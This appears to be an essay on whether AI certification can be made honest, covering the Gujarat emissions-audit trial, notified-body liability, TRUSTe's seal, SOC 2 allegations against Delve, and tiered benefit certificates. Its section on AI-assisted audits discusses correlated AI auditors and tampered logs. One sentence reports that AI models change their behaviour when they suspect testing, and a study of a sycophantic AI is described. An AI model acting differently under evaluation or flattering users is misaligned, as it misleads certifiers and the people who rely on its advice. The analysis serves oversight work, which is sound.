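The trial also cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because plants received them all together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can cancel the effect of higher pay with a side payment. Back-checks alone are weak if a reputation for leniency still wins clients, and random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work.

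Gujarat later adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations and supported this one, the regulator approved random allocation, a predetermined fee and checks by academic experts in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. J-PAL describes software that assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose the assignments. Plants now pay the fixed fee. In principle, paying gives a plant no influence if it can neither pick its auditor nor bargain over the fee. Neither account measures whether the statewide scheme works as well as the trial did.

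### Would it work for AI?

AI certification has the same conflict of interest, and the trial suggests that firms can become more honest without new staff or training if their incentives change. However, Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors and that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

Back-checks could be easier for software than for factories. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest measurements may differ. With software, a certifier can keep a copy of the exact version it tested, and a second assessor can run the same bias test on that copy. This works for measuring the gap between the shares of men and women that a hiring tool shortlists, but it works badly for a requirement as general as "transparency", on which two honest assessors could disagree.

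Back-checks also deter less when a certifier handles few cases. If a scheme rechecks 20% of certificates and every recheck finds the fault, a certifier that wrongly passes ten systems has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of escaping notice, while one that wrongly passes two has a 64% chance. A new scheme that issues a handful of certificates a year would need to recheck far more than 20% of them for the same deterrent effect.

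Random assignment needs enough competent certifiers to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second. If only three bodies can assess face recognition and two of them have advised the applicant, only one independent certifier remains. AI assessors may also need weeks to understand a complicated product. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

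The largest difference is that the law required the Gujarat audits, though roughly 30% of plants filed no report in a given year. If a voluntary AI scheme assigned assessors at random, applicants who disliked this could go to another. The regulator in Gujarat could also cut off a plant's electricity, whereas a company that loses an ethics mark can usually keep selling. More honest certificates would still help buyers, but they might not improve the products much.

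The notified-body procedure for biometric systems is a closer match, because those providers can't sell their systems without an assessment. For systems under the AI Office, the Commission, not the provider, will also pass the assessment to a notified body.

### When a certified product harms someone

Liability could give a certifier a financial reason to refuse unsafe products, whoever pays its fee. The best-known test of this idea involves breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) recounts that PIP was found in 2010 to have used low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for the implants.

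Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that it could have discovered the wrong silicone by checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices. According to the law firm CMS (2017), a German court dismissed her claim in 2013 and an appeal court agreed. In April 2015 Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of notified bodies.

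French judges had taken a different view. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, written before the EU court ruled, reports that a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived the company.

In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the EU court confirmed on 16 February 2017 that a notified body's role is to protect the people who end up with the device, but left national courts to decide whether those people can claim compensation from the notified body (Palmer and Campbell, 2017). The court also held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But once a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its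 obligations.

Under the ruling, a notified body takes a risk if it ignores a warning, but it is not responsible for every fraud it misses. This limit is reasonable because even a careful assessor can be deceived. However, it gives a notified body less reason to look for problems if its duty to investigate starts only after it has found one.

The ruling concerned a medical-device directive that the EU has since replaced, so courts would still have to decide what notified bodies owe people under the AI Act. The Act also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which supports a similar reading. Suppose a notified body learns that a certified face-recognition system has begun to confuse shoppers with known thieves. If it does nothing, a shopper the police wrongly detain as a result would have a better argument against it than if nobody had reported a problem.

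Claims against the certifier of a hiring tool would be much harder to prove. A rejected applicant might have to show that the tool was biased, that a careful certifier would have noticed, and that they would otherwise have got the job. Voluntary certifiers also work under contracts with their clients, and these may not give applicants any rights. Liability is therefore a stronger incentive when the harm is physical and easy to trace than when it is thousands of lost opportunities.

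### Independence when the assessor uses AI

The formal rules deal with people and money, but assessors now use AI agents for some of the checking. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes: who controls the auditor, which AI components the auditor shares with the system it examines, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

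| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared AI components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | Same model family and version, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider could rewrite |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with an outside witness, which reveal later changes |
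| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared trained component, and a separate route to the data | Records from a protected computing environment, which also guards against fabrication at the start |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. For example, an audit gets a 3 for control if a regulator appoints the auditor, but its overall grade is 0 if that auditor uses the developer's model and trusts the agent's own account of what it did. The argument for this rule is that someone who wants an undeserved good result only has to exploit the weakest point.

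Ghanem and Al-Bander give notified bodies under the AI Act a 3 for control. That seems too generous, because grade 3 requires a third party to appoint and pay the auditor, but most providers choose and pay their own notified body. A 2 would fit better. They are right that neither the Act's rules on choosing an assessment route nor ISO/IEC 42006 deals with the other two axes.

Shared components matter because similar models tend to make similar mistakes. For example, a CV-screening tool might favour applications written by the language model it is built on. An AI assessor based on the same model may share this bias and fail to flag the skewed scores, even if another company supplies the assessor.

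Adding more AI assessors helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey sampling. If *n* auditors are equally likely to miss a fault, and ρ is the correlation between any two auditors' misses, the number of effectively independent opinions is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Averaging the opinions of *n* independent auditors divides the variance by *n*. If each pair of opinions has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, so the *n* auditors are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five auditors count as 5/3, or about 1.7, and a hundred count as 1.98. No number of auditors could count as more than two.

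Using models from different vendors may not make their checks independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. The judges were scoring text, so the figure may not apply to audits. A human or a simple program with fixed rules can repeat an important check without sharing any of the AI components, but can still miss the same difficult cases.

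Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different audits of a purchasing agent would catch. In one example, an internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. It catches and reports 5.9% of two kinds of fault that the purchasing agent missed, such as a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, and none of two other kinds, such as an operator rewriting the log. An outside firm using the same model family on better-protected records finds 8.9% of the kind of fault it detects least often. An internal team with different AI components and the best evidence finds 51.6% of the kind it detects least often.

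These figures come from a mathematical model whose parameters Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed rather than measured. They got 5.9% by assuming that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the system under audit, and that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out false alarms and any faults that human auditors find on their own.

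Even within the model, taking the lowest grade as the overall grade can rank an audit that detects less above one that detects more. The internal team that finds 51.6% gets an overall grade of 1 because it reports to the same managers as the people it audits. An outside audit with 2 on every axis gets a higher grade but finds 45.8% of its worst-detected faults. A report should therefore give all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend. It should also state what the evidence covers, because a genuine record can be incomplete. In one collection of web records that Ghanem and Al-Bander discuss, 74 readings stopped exactly at the recording program's size limit.

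The proposal would cost certifiers little to adopt, but someone other than the certifiers should assign the grades. One company has already given its own services a 2 for control, and Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that this claim is itself grade 0.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A public certifier | It has no need to win clients | Political pressure, limited staff and reliance on the applicant's evidence |
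| Pooled funding at fixed fees | The applicant can't reward a favourable result through the fee | Applicants can still look for a lenient certifier unless someone else assigns one |
| Random assignment | A reputation for leniency brings in no business | It needs several competent certifiers, and side payments remain possible |
| Published reports | Outsiders can spot careless or lenient decisions | Few readers can judge them, and companies may remove important evidence |
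| Liability | A bad certificate can cost the certifier money | It works only after harm, and only if victims can prove their case |

Random assignment combined with fixed fees and back-checks has the best evidence, because Duflo and colleagues tested that combination in a working market. A public certifier is attractive where the state already has the expertise, and Quiniou thought a public certifier could vet assessors and manage lobbying over court software. But officials can be lenient too. Gujarat introduced private audits because its High Court thought government inspections had failed.

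A scheme owner could try much of the Gujarat package without a new law. IEEE SA, for example, could charge applicants a fixed fee, draw an assessor at random from its authorised list and have another assessor repeat some of the tests. It might lose applicants to schemes that let them choose their assessor. Large buyers could prevent this by accepting only certificates from schemes that assign the assessor.

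Cost is a reasonable objection. The fixed fee in Gujarat was almost twice what plants had been paying. Duflo and colleagues estimated the total extra cost, including cleaner equipment, at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. For AI, rechecks need not be expensive. If a full assessment takes 40 days, repeating one in five adds an average of 8 days per certificate. If the bias tests take 5 of those days, repeating only those tests at the same rate adds an average of one day. A single flat fee would be unfair to the makers of simple products, so a scheme might need several price bands.

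The shortage of experts without industry ties is harder to solve. An AI company might want to hire anyone who can examine a large language model properly. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that auditors who meet the top grade for control "barely exist". It makes more sense to bar assessors only from assessing companies they have recently worked for or advised, as the two-year rule for management-system certifiers does. Banning everyone who has ever worked for an AI company would exclude many of the people who know where the faults are likely to be.

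The few experts with no ties would be most useful as back-checkers. The engineering colleges in Gujarat were a good choice because they were not allowed to audit the plants whose readings they repeated. Universities could do the same for AI, provided they disclose any money or computing power they receive from AI companies. If 20 independent experts can each complete five full assessments a year, they could issue 100 certificates, or oversee 500 by rechecking one in five.

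## Does a certificate show that a system deserves trust?

Certification can fail in three ways. Certified products may be no better than the rest, buyers may ignore certificates or trust them too much, and makers may get certified without improving anything. Even a scheme that selects good products could have no effect if buyers ignore it. A scheme could also lead people to trust products they should avoid, as a privacy seal for websites seems to have done in the 2000s.

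### TRUSTe's seal and the sites behind it

The US certifier TRUSTe awarded a seal to websites that met its privacy rules, and sites such as eBay displayed it where visitors registered. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether the seal was a reliable sign of a trustworthy site. Edelman measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited websites. The systems gave each web form a new email address and counted the messages that followed. They also installed each downloadable program on a separate virtual computer and checked for spyware. Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular websites.

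| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference persisted when Edelman controlled for site popularity and type. It narrowed but remained when he compared only sites with downloads or email sign-up forms, which can fail an automated test in more ways than a simple page.

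Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the most likely to take part. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, but a site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses may gain a great deal. A strict certifier would reject that site, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week.

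Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an exact test of a seal. Write *t* for a trustworthy site and *s* for a site with the seal:

P(*t* | *s*) = P(*t*) × P(*s* | *t*) / P(*s*)

The seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones, which means P(*s* | *t*) must be greater than P(*s*), the share of all sites that have the seal. In Edelman's data, about 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

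TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides' figures could be right. Suppose 1,000 sites apply, 100 of them untrustworthy, and the certifier refuses 120, including half of the untrustworthy ones. That leaves 50 untrustworthy sites among the 880 certified, or 5.7%, which is more than double the rate among uncertified sites.

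A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe had no rule against sending huge amounts of email or bundling spyware with a download, so a site could meet its requirements and still harm visitors. Edelman answers that visitors take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. That seems right, and the seal would then mislead them even if TRUSTe applied its rules correctly. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

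The rival seal, BBBOnLine, had stricter rules and required sites to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. If its sites had been no better than others, about 7 would have been untrustworthy, and a result of 3 or fewer would happen by chance about 7% of the time. This suggests but does not prove that strictness helps. BBBOnLine's care also made it slow. It had issued 631 certificates in total and had a backlog, and it later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

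TRUSTe's members seem to have become less trustworthy over time. Across its whole member list, not only the most popular sites, none of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman suggests that the first members gave the seal a good name, which later members exploited because users were slow to notice the change. But he judged past members by their behaviour at the time of his study, so this trend is less certain than the main comparison. AI schemes could still decline in the same way, since their first certificates often go to well-known organisations with a reputation to protect.

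### The checks that TRUSTe skipped

In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, accused TRUSTe of failing to carry out promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The agency also objected that sites still described TRUSTe as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case, according to The Register's *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges* (2014). The FTC's final order (2015) prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

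After a missed recertification, someone who saw the seal in 2012 might have been relying on a check from years earlier, with no way of knowing. The lapse does not show that the site had broken any rule. The case also shows that a certifier can get into legal trouble for falsely describing its procedures, even if nobody proves that a certified product did harm. An AI certifier that advertised quarterly tests and skipped them could face a similar complaint.

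### Compliance reports that nobody may have checked

A more recent dispute concerns SOC 2, a US standard under which an independent accountant examines how a service company protects its customers' data. The accountant issues an audit report, though many companies call themselves "SOC 2 certified". Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates quickly.

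In March 2026 an anonymous client accused Delve of inventing evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, analysed 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, most of them apparently drafts, and found the same sentence about device security in 493. That alone proves little, because companies often start from the same template. The auditors' findings are more troubling, since some drafts contained test results and a favourable conclusion before the client had described its system. All 259 reports covering a period of operation also stated that no customer had left during that period, so the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data.

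That would be an unlikely coincidence. If each company had a 90% chance of losing no customers in three months, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.9^259, or about one in 700 billion. Even if each company's chance were 99%, the chance that all 259 lost none would be only about 7%.

Delve denies the accusations. In The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), one founder blames "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". Delve says that it does not conduct audits and that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, according to TechInformed. It has offered customers free re-audits. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, The Tech reports. The accusations come from an anonymous author and are not the findings of a court or regulator. IANS's *Delve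 Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may themselves be liable if the accusations are true.

LiteLLM, an AI product that connects applications to language models, was in the news at the same time for a malware incident. Its website was advertising SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certification when the incident occurred. The company's chief executive later announced that it would recertify through another compliance company and was looking for independent auditors (Dholakia, *LiteLLM + Vanta*). The incident shows that a product with security credentials can still be compromised, but not that such products are compromised more often than others.

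To repeat Edelman's comparison for AI, a researcher would need incident records for certified and uncertified systems that do similar work. If 2.5% of one group and 5% of the other had a serious incident each year, the study would need about 900 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Schemes that have issued a few dozen certificates are too small for such a study.

### The limits of test results

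Even an honest certifier with a good test may measure the wrong thing. Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish a system's outputs, such as benchmark scores and refusal rates, from its outcomes, which are its effects on people when it is used. A triage tool might rank patients correctly in a test and still delay treatment because nurses have to enter the same information twice. The assessor would have to watch the hospital at work to find this out.

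Tests also cover only some of the inputs that a system might receive. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every possible input. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, give the example of automated investment advice. A proof could guarantee that a customer who wants to avoid risk always gets a low-risk portfolio:

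for every input *x*, if RiskAverse(*x*), then LowRisk(*f*(*x*))

Here *f* is the advisor. If the property does not hold, the proof-search software returns an input that breaks it. A proof is much stronger evidence than a test on 1,000 customers, but only about that one property. Someone still has to define "low-risk", and a portfolio that fits the definition can lose money. Nobody has an equally exact formula for treating job applicants fairly.

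Recent AI models also often suspect that they are being tested and may change their behaviour, which weakens any certificate based on tests alone.

### Do people believe certificates?

The FTC said when it announced the TRUSTe case, "Seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers" (Bailey, 2014, *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers*). Companies seem to agree, since hundreds renewed TRUSTe's seal year after year. Edelman cites a study of price-comparison websites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers.

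Experiments on whether AI labels increase trust have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labelling, contrasts two earlier findings. In a 2023 study using qualitative and quantitative methods, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues found that certification labels for trustworthy AI increased trust. Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found no such effect in 2024.

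Tausch and colleagues, including Wischnewski, then ran an online experiment with 520 people. Participants imagined that they had inherited money and decided how much of it to let an advisor invest. Three groups had an automated advisor. The first learned nothing about its quality, the second learned that a reliable agency had certified its processes as unbiased, and the third learned that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would consider their preferences. The fourth group had a certified human advisor.

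The type of assurance had almost no effect on trust or on how dependable people thought the advisor was, but it did affect how well they felt they understood the advisor. The median investment was higher with the formally verified advisor, though this difference was only descriptive. If the groups were equal in size, each had 130 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups was about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the study could have missed a small effect. People were also investing imaginary money, and they may have cared less about a certificate than they would have with their own savings at stake.

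After deciding, participants learned whether the investment had succeeded, and this changed their trust substantially. They gave more weight to this one result than to a mathematical proof, although a single result is poor evidence of an advisor's quality because luck affects it. The public therefore seems unlikely to notice whether a certificate rests on a thorough examination or a quick review.

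A "trust tipping point", an idea that Tausch and colleagues take from earlier research, may explain the mixed results. Labels would increase trust in a system that people doubt, but add nothing once people trust it enough. If so, a certificate would help an unknown start-up more than a famous company. That would be good for competition if the start-up's product is sound, but it would also give the makers of dubious products the strongest reason to apply, as with TRUSTe.

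The wording on a label may matter little. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), the label "trustworthy" made no statistically significant difference to whether people thought that AI in cars abuses its advantage over users. That result comes from one question in a longer survey, so it is weak evidence about trust in general.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels with the opposite purpose. Its 2,610 participants used an AI system that tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three warnings of increasing severity. The mildest, which disclosed only that the system was an AI, had no detectable effect. A warning about the flattery lowered trust in the system's morals by 0.18 standard deviations, which would put the average person who saw it at about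 the 43rd percentile of those who saw no label. But the labels had little effect on how far people followed the system's advice.

Warnings and certificates may not work in the same way, but the experiment shows that a label can change people's opinion of a system without changing what they do. A survey that measures only trust is therefore a poor guide to a certificate's effects. This also applies to the TÜV association's finding that most Germans consider independent seals important. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey of US investors in which about 71% of those who had used automated advisors called professional designations very important when choosing a financial advisor, but participants in their own study hardly responded to a certificate.

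If people mostly ignore certificates, a bad certificate does less harm, but makers also have less reason to improve their systems to earn a good one. The risk of unearned trust is greatest where a seal is both persuasive and easy to get. Professional buyers may behave differently from the people in these experiments, because a purchasing department can require a certificate even if it doesn't make anyone there trust the system more.

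### A proposal to certify benefits

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates that give makers a reason to do more than avoid harm. Their July 2026 paper reviews ten instruments for governing AI, which they chose to represent different types, including laws, standards, benchmarks and labels. They scored each one as strong, partial or none on several dimensions, using public documents. Four of the ten received these scores:

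| Instrument | Impact | Independent assurance | Coverage of the system's life | Signal to the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Strong | Strong | None |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong |

None of the ten scored "strong" on impact, and none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. A school could buy an AI tutor that meets every rule on privacy and bias and find that its pupils learn no more than before.

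The scores are the researchers' judgements, and some are debatable. The researchers rate the AI Act "strong" for assurance, although most providers of the high-risk systems it lists will assess themselves. They rate ISO/IEC 42001 "none" as a market signal, although Anthropic and Salesforce advertised their certificates. They say they use eight dimensions, but their table shows only seven. The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, has an interest in the conclusion because it could gain influence if certification spread. But the finding about benefits doesn't depend on these scores, and anyone can check it against the published requirements.

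Whether a certificate should cover benefits at all is less clear. Buyers don't expect a kettle's safety mark to show that the kettle is useful, because they can judge that for themselves. The case for certifying benefits is stronger for AI tutors or medical tools, because a school or hospital can't easily tell whether better results came from the tool. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that a technology with known risks needs some benefit to justify using it.

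One proposal is to award certificates in tiers. The lowest tier would mainly require evidence that responsible firms already produce, such as safety evaluations and incident records. Higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence of good outcomes. This follows the practice in medicine, where randomised trials count for more than observational studies, which count for more than expert opinion. Independent bodies would check the evidence and disclose their conflicts of interest, and communities affected by a system would help define what counts as a benefit.

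The tiers would encourage companies to gather better evidence over time, but a system could get an entry-level certificate for trustworthy AI before anyone has the long-term evidence of outcomes that the paper's definition of "trustworthy" requires. A company would probably advertise the certification more prominently than the tier.

### The comparisons with green buildings and SOC 2

Papakonstantinou and colleagues take the idea of tiers partly from LEED, the green-building rating system. A building earns credit for energy, water, materials, indoor environment and its site, and can reach one of four levels without a perfect score on any of them. Non-experts can understand the result. But the paper offers no evidence that LEED changed how people build or that rated buildings perform better, so the comparison supports the tiered format more than it supports any claim that the format works.

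Partial credit also suits buildings better than hiring tools. A building can reasonably make up for wasting some water by saving energy, but excellent documentation should not make up for a hiring tool's discrimination against women. Papakonstantinou and colleagues do want a minimum standard on risk beneath the tiers, which would prevent the worst trade-offs if it set a firm limit on each serious harm. A hiring tool's errors are also harder to measure than a building's electricity use, because no meter counts the good applicants the tool rejected.

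SOC 2 is better evidence that buyers can make a voluntary standard spread. Large companies began to require SOC 2 reports from their suppliers, and the suppliers obtained them though no law required it. AI certification could spread the same way if large employers or public bodies refused to buy uncertified systems.

However, a buyer who only checks that a report exists rewards the supplier that gets one most cheaply. DeepDelver says that Delve's price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during the sales talks, with ISO/IEC 27001 and a security test included, and that Delve promised to cut hundreds of hours of work to ten. Whether or not the accusations of fraud are true, a hurried customer compares offers on price and hours of work. The accounting profession is aware of the pressure on quality. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the US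 accountants' institute has issued guidance for reviewers of firms' SOC 2 work, as firms do more of it. The institute is also piloting a certification for AI systems and agents with AIUC, the insurance start-up, and the Journal of Accountancy expects its full launch in early 2027.

SOC 2 therefore shows that demand from buyers can lead many companies to get a report, but not that the companies became more secure as a result. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine suggest that the market may even favour the more lenient certifier, since TRUSTe had over a thousand members while the stricter BBBOnLine closed to new applicants.

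### Objections to the proposal

Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply to the objection that companies cannot yet measure what such a certificate would require. They say leading AI developers already have evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records, so certifiers mainly need to standardise and verify this evidence. The tiers would let each company limit its costs to what its ambitions justify, and the thresholds could rise as measurement improves.

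This is convincing for the lowest tier but not for the higher ones. The existing records mostly concern harm and the behaviour of models, and the paper itself says that no mature measures of benefit exist. Suppose an AI tutor raises the share of pupils who pass an exam from 70% to 73%. A trial would need about 3,500 pupils with the tutor and 3,500 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and the developer might replace the model before the exam. Only large companies could afford many such trials, so reaching the top tier might depend partly on a company's budget.

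Another objection is that governments, not voluntary certifiers, should decide what AI systems must do. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that law has more democratic authority and more power to compel, but they argue that it moves too slowly and that certification can give buyers some basis for judging systems in the meantime. In their scheme, law sets the minimum, standards turn it into technical requirements, and certifiers check whether systems meet those standards. They point to Connecticut, whose governor signed a law in June 2026 setting up a pilot programme for independent verification organisations, the type of body that California's SB 813 would have approved.

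The postponement of the EU's high-risk rules supports their point about speed. But voluntary certification can also delay the law. Edelman recounts that the companies behind TRUSTe preferred private certification to the regulation the FTC was threatening. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive online privacy rules, and fifteen years later it took action against TRUSTe. A government that relies on an AI certificate while it prepares a law should therefore check the certifier's work from the start.

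Papakonstantinou and colleagues write that perhaps the most practical objection is that buyers may not care enough, since many choose by price, convenience or brand. They propose making certificates part of purchasing rules, investors' checks and insurance pricing. Given the experiments so far, this is a better plan than relying on ordinary users to notice a label. But it would also make an easily obtained certificate more valuable to the makers of bad products. A purchasing department that requires a certificate should therefore also ask for the test results behind it and occasionally pay someone else to repeat a few of the tests.
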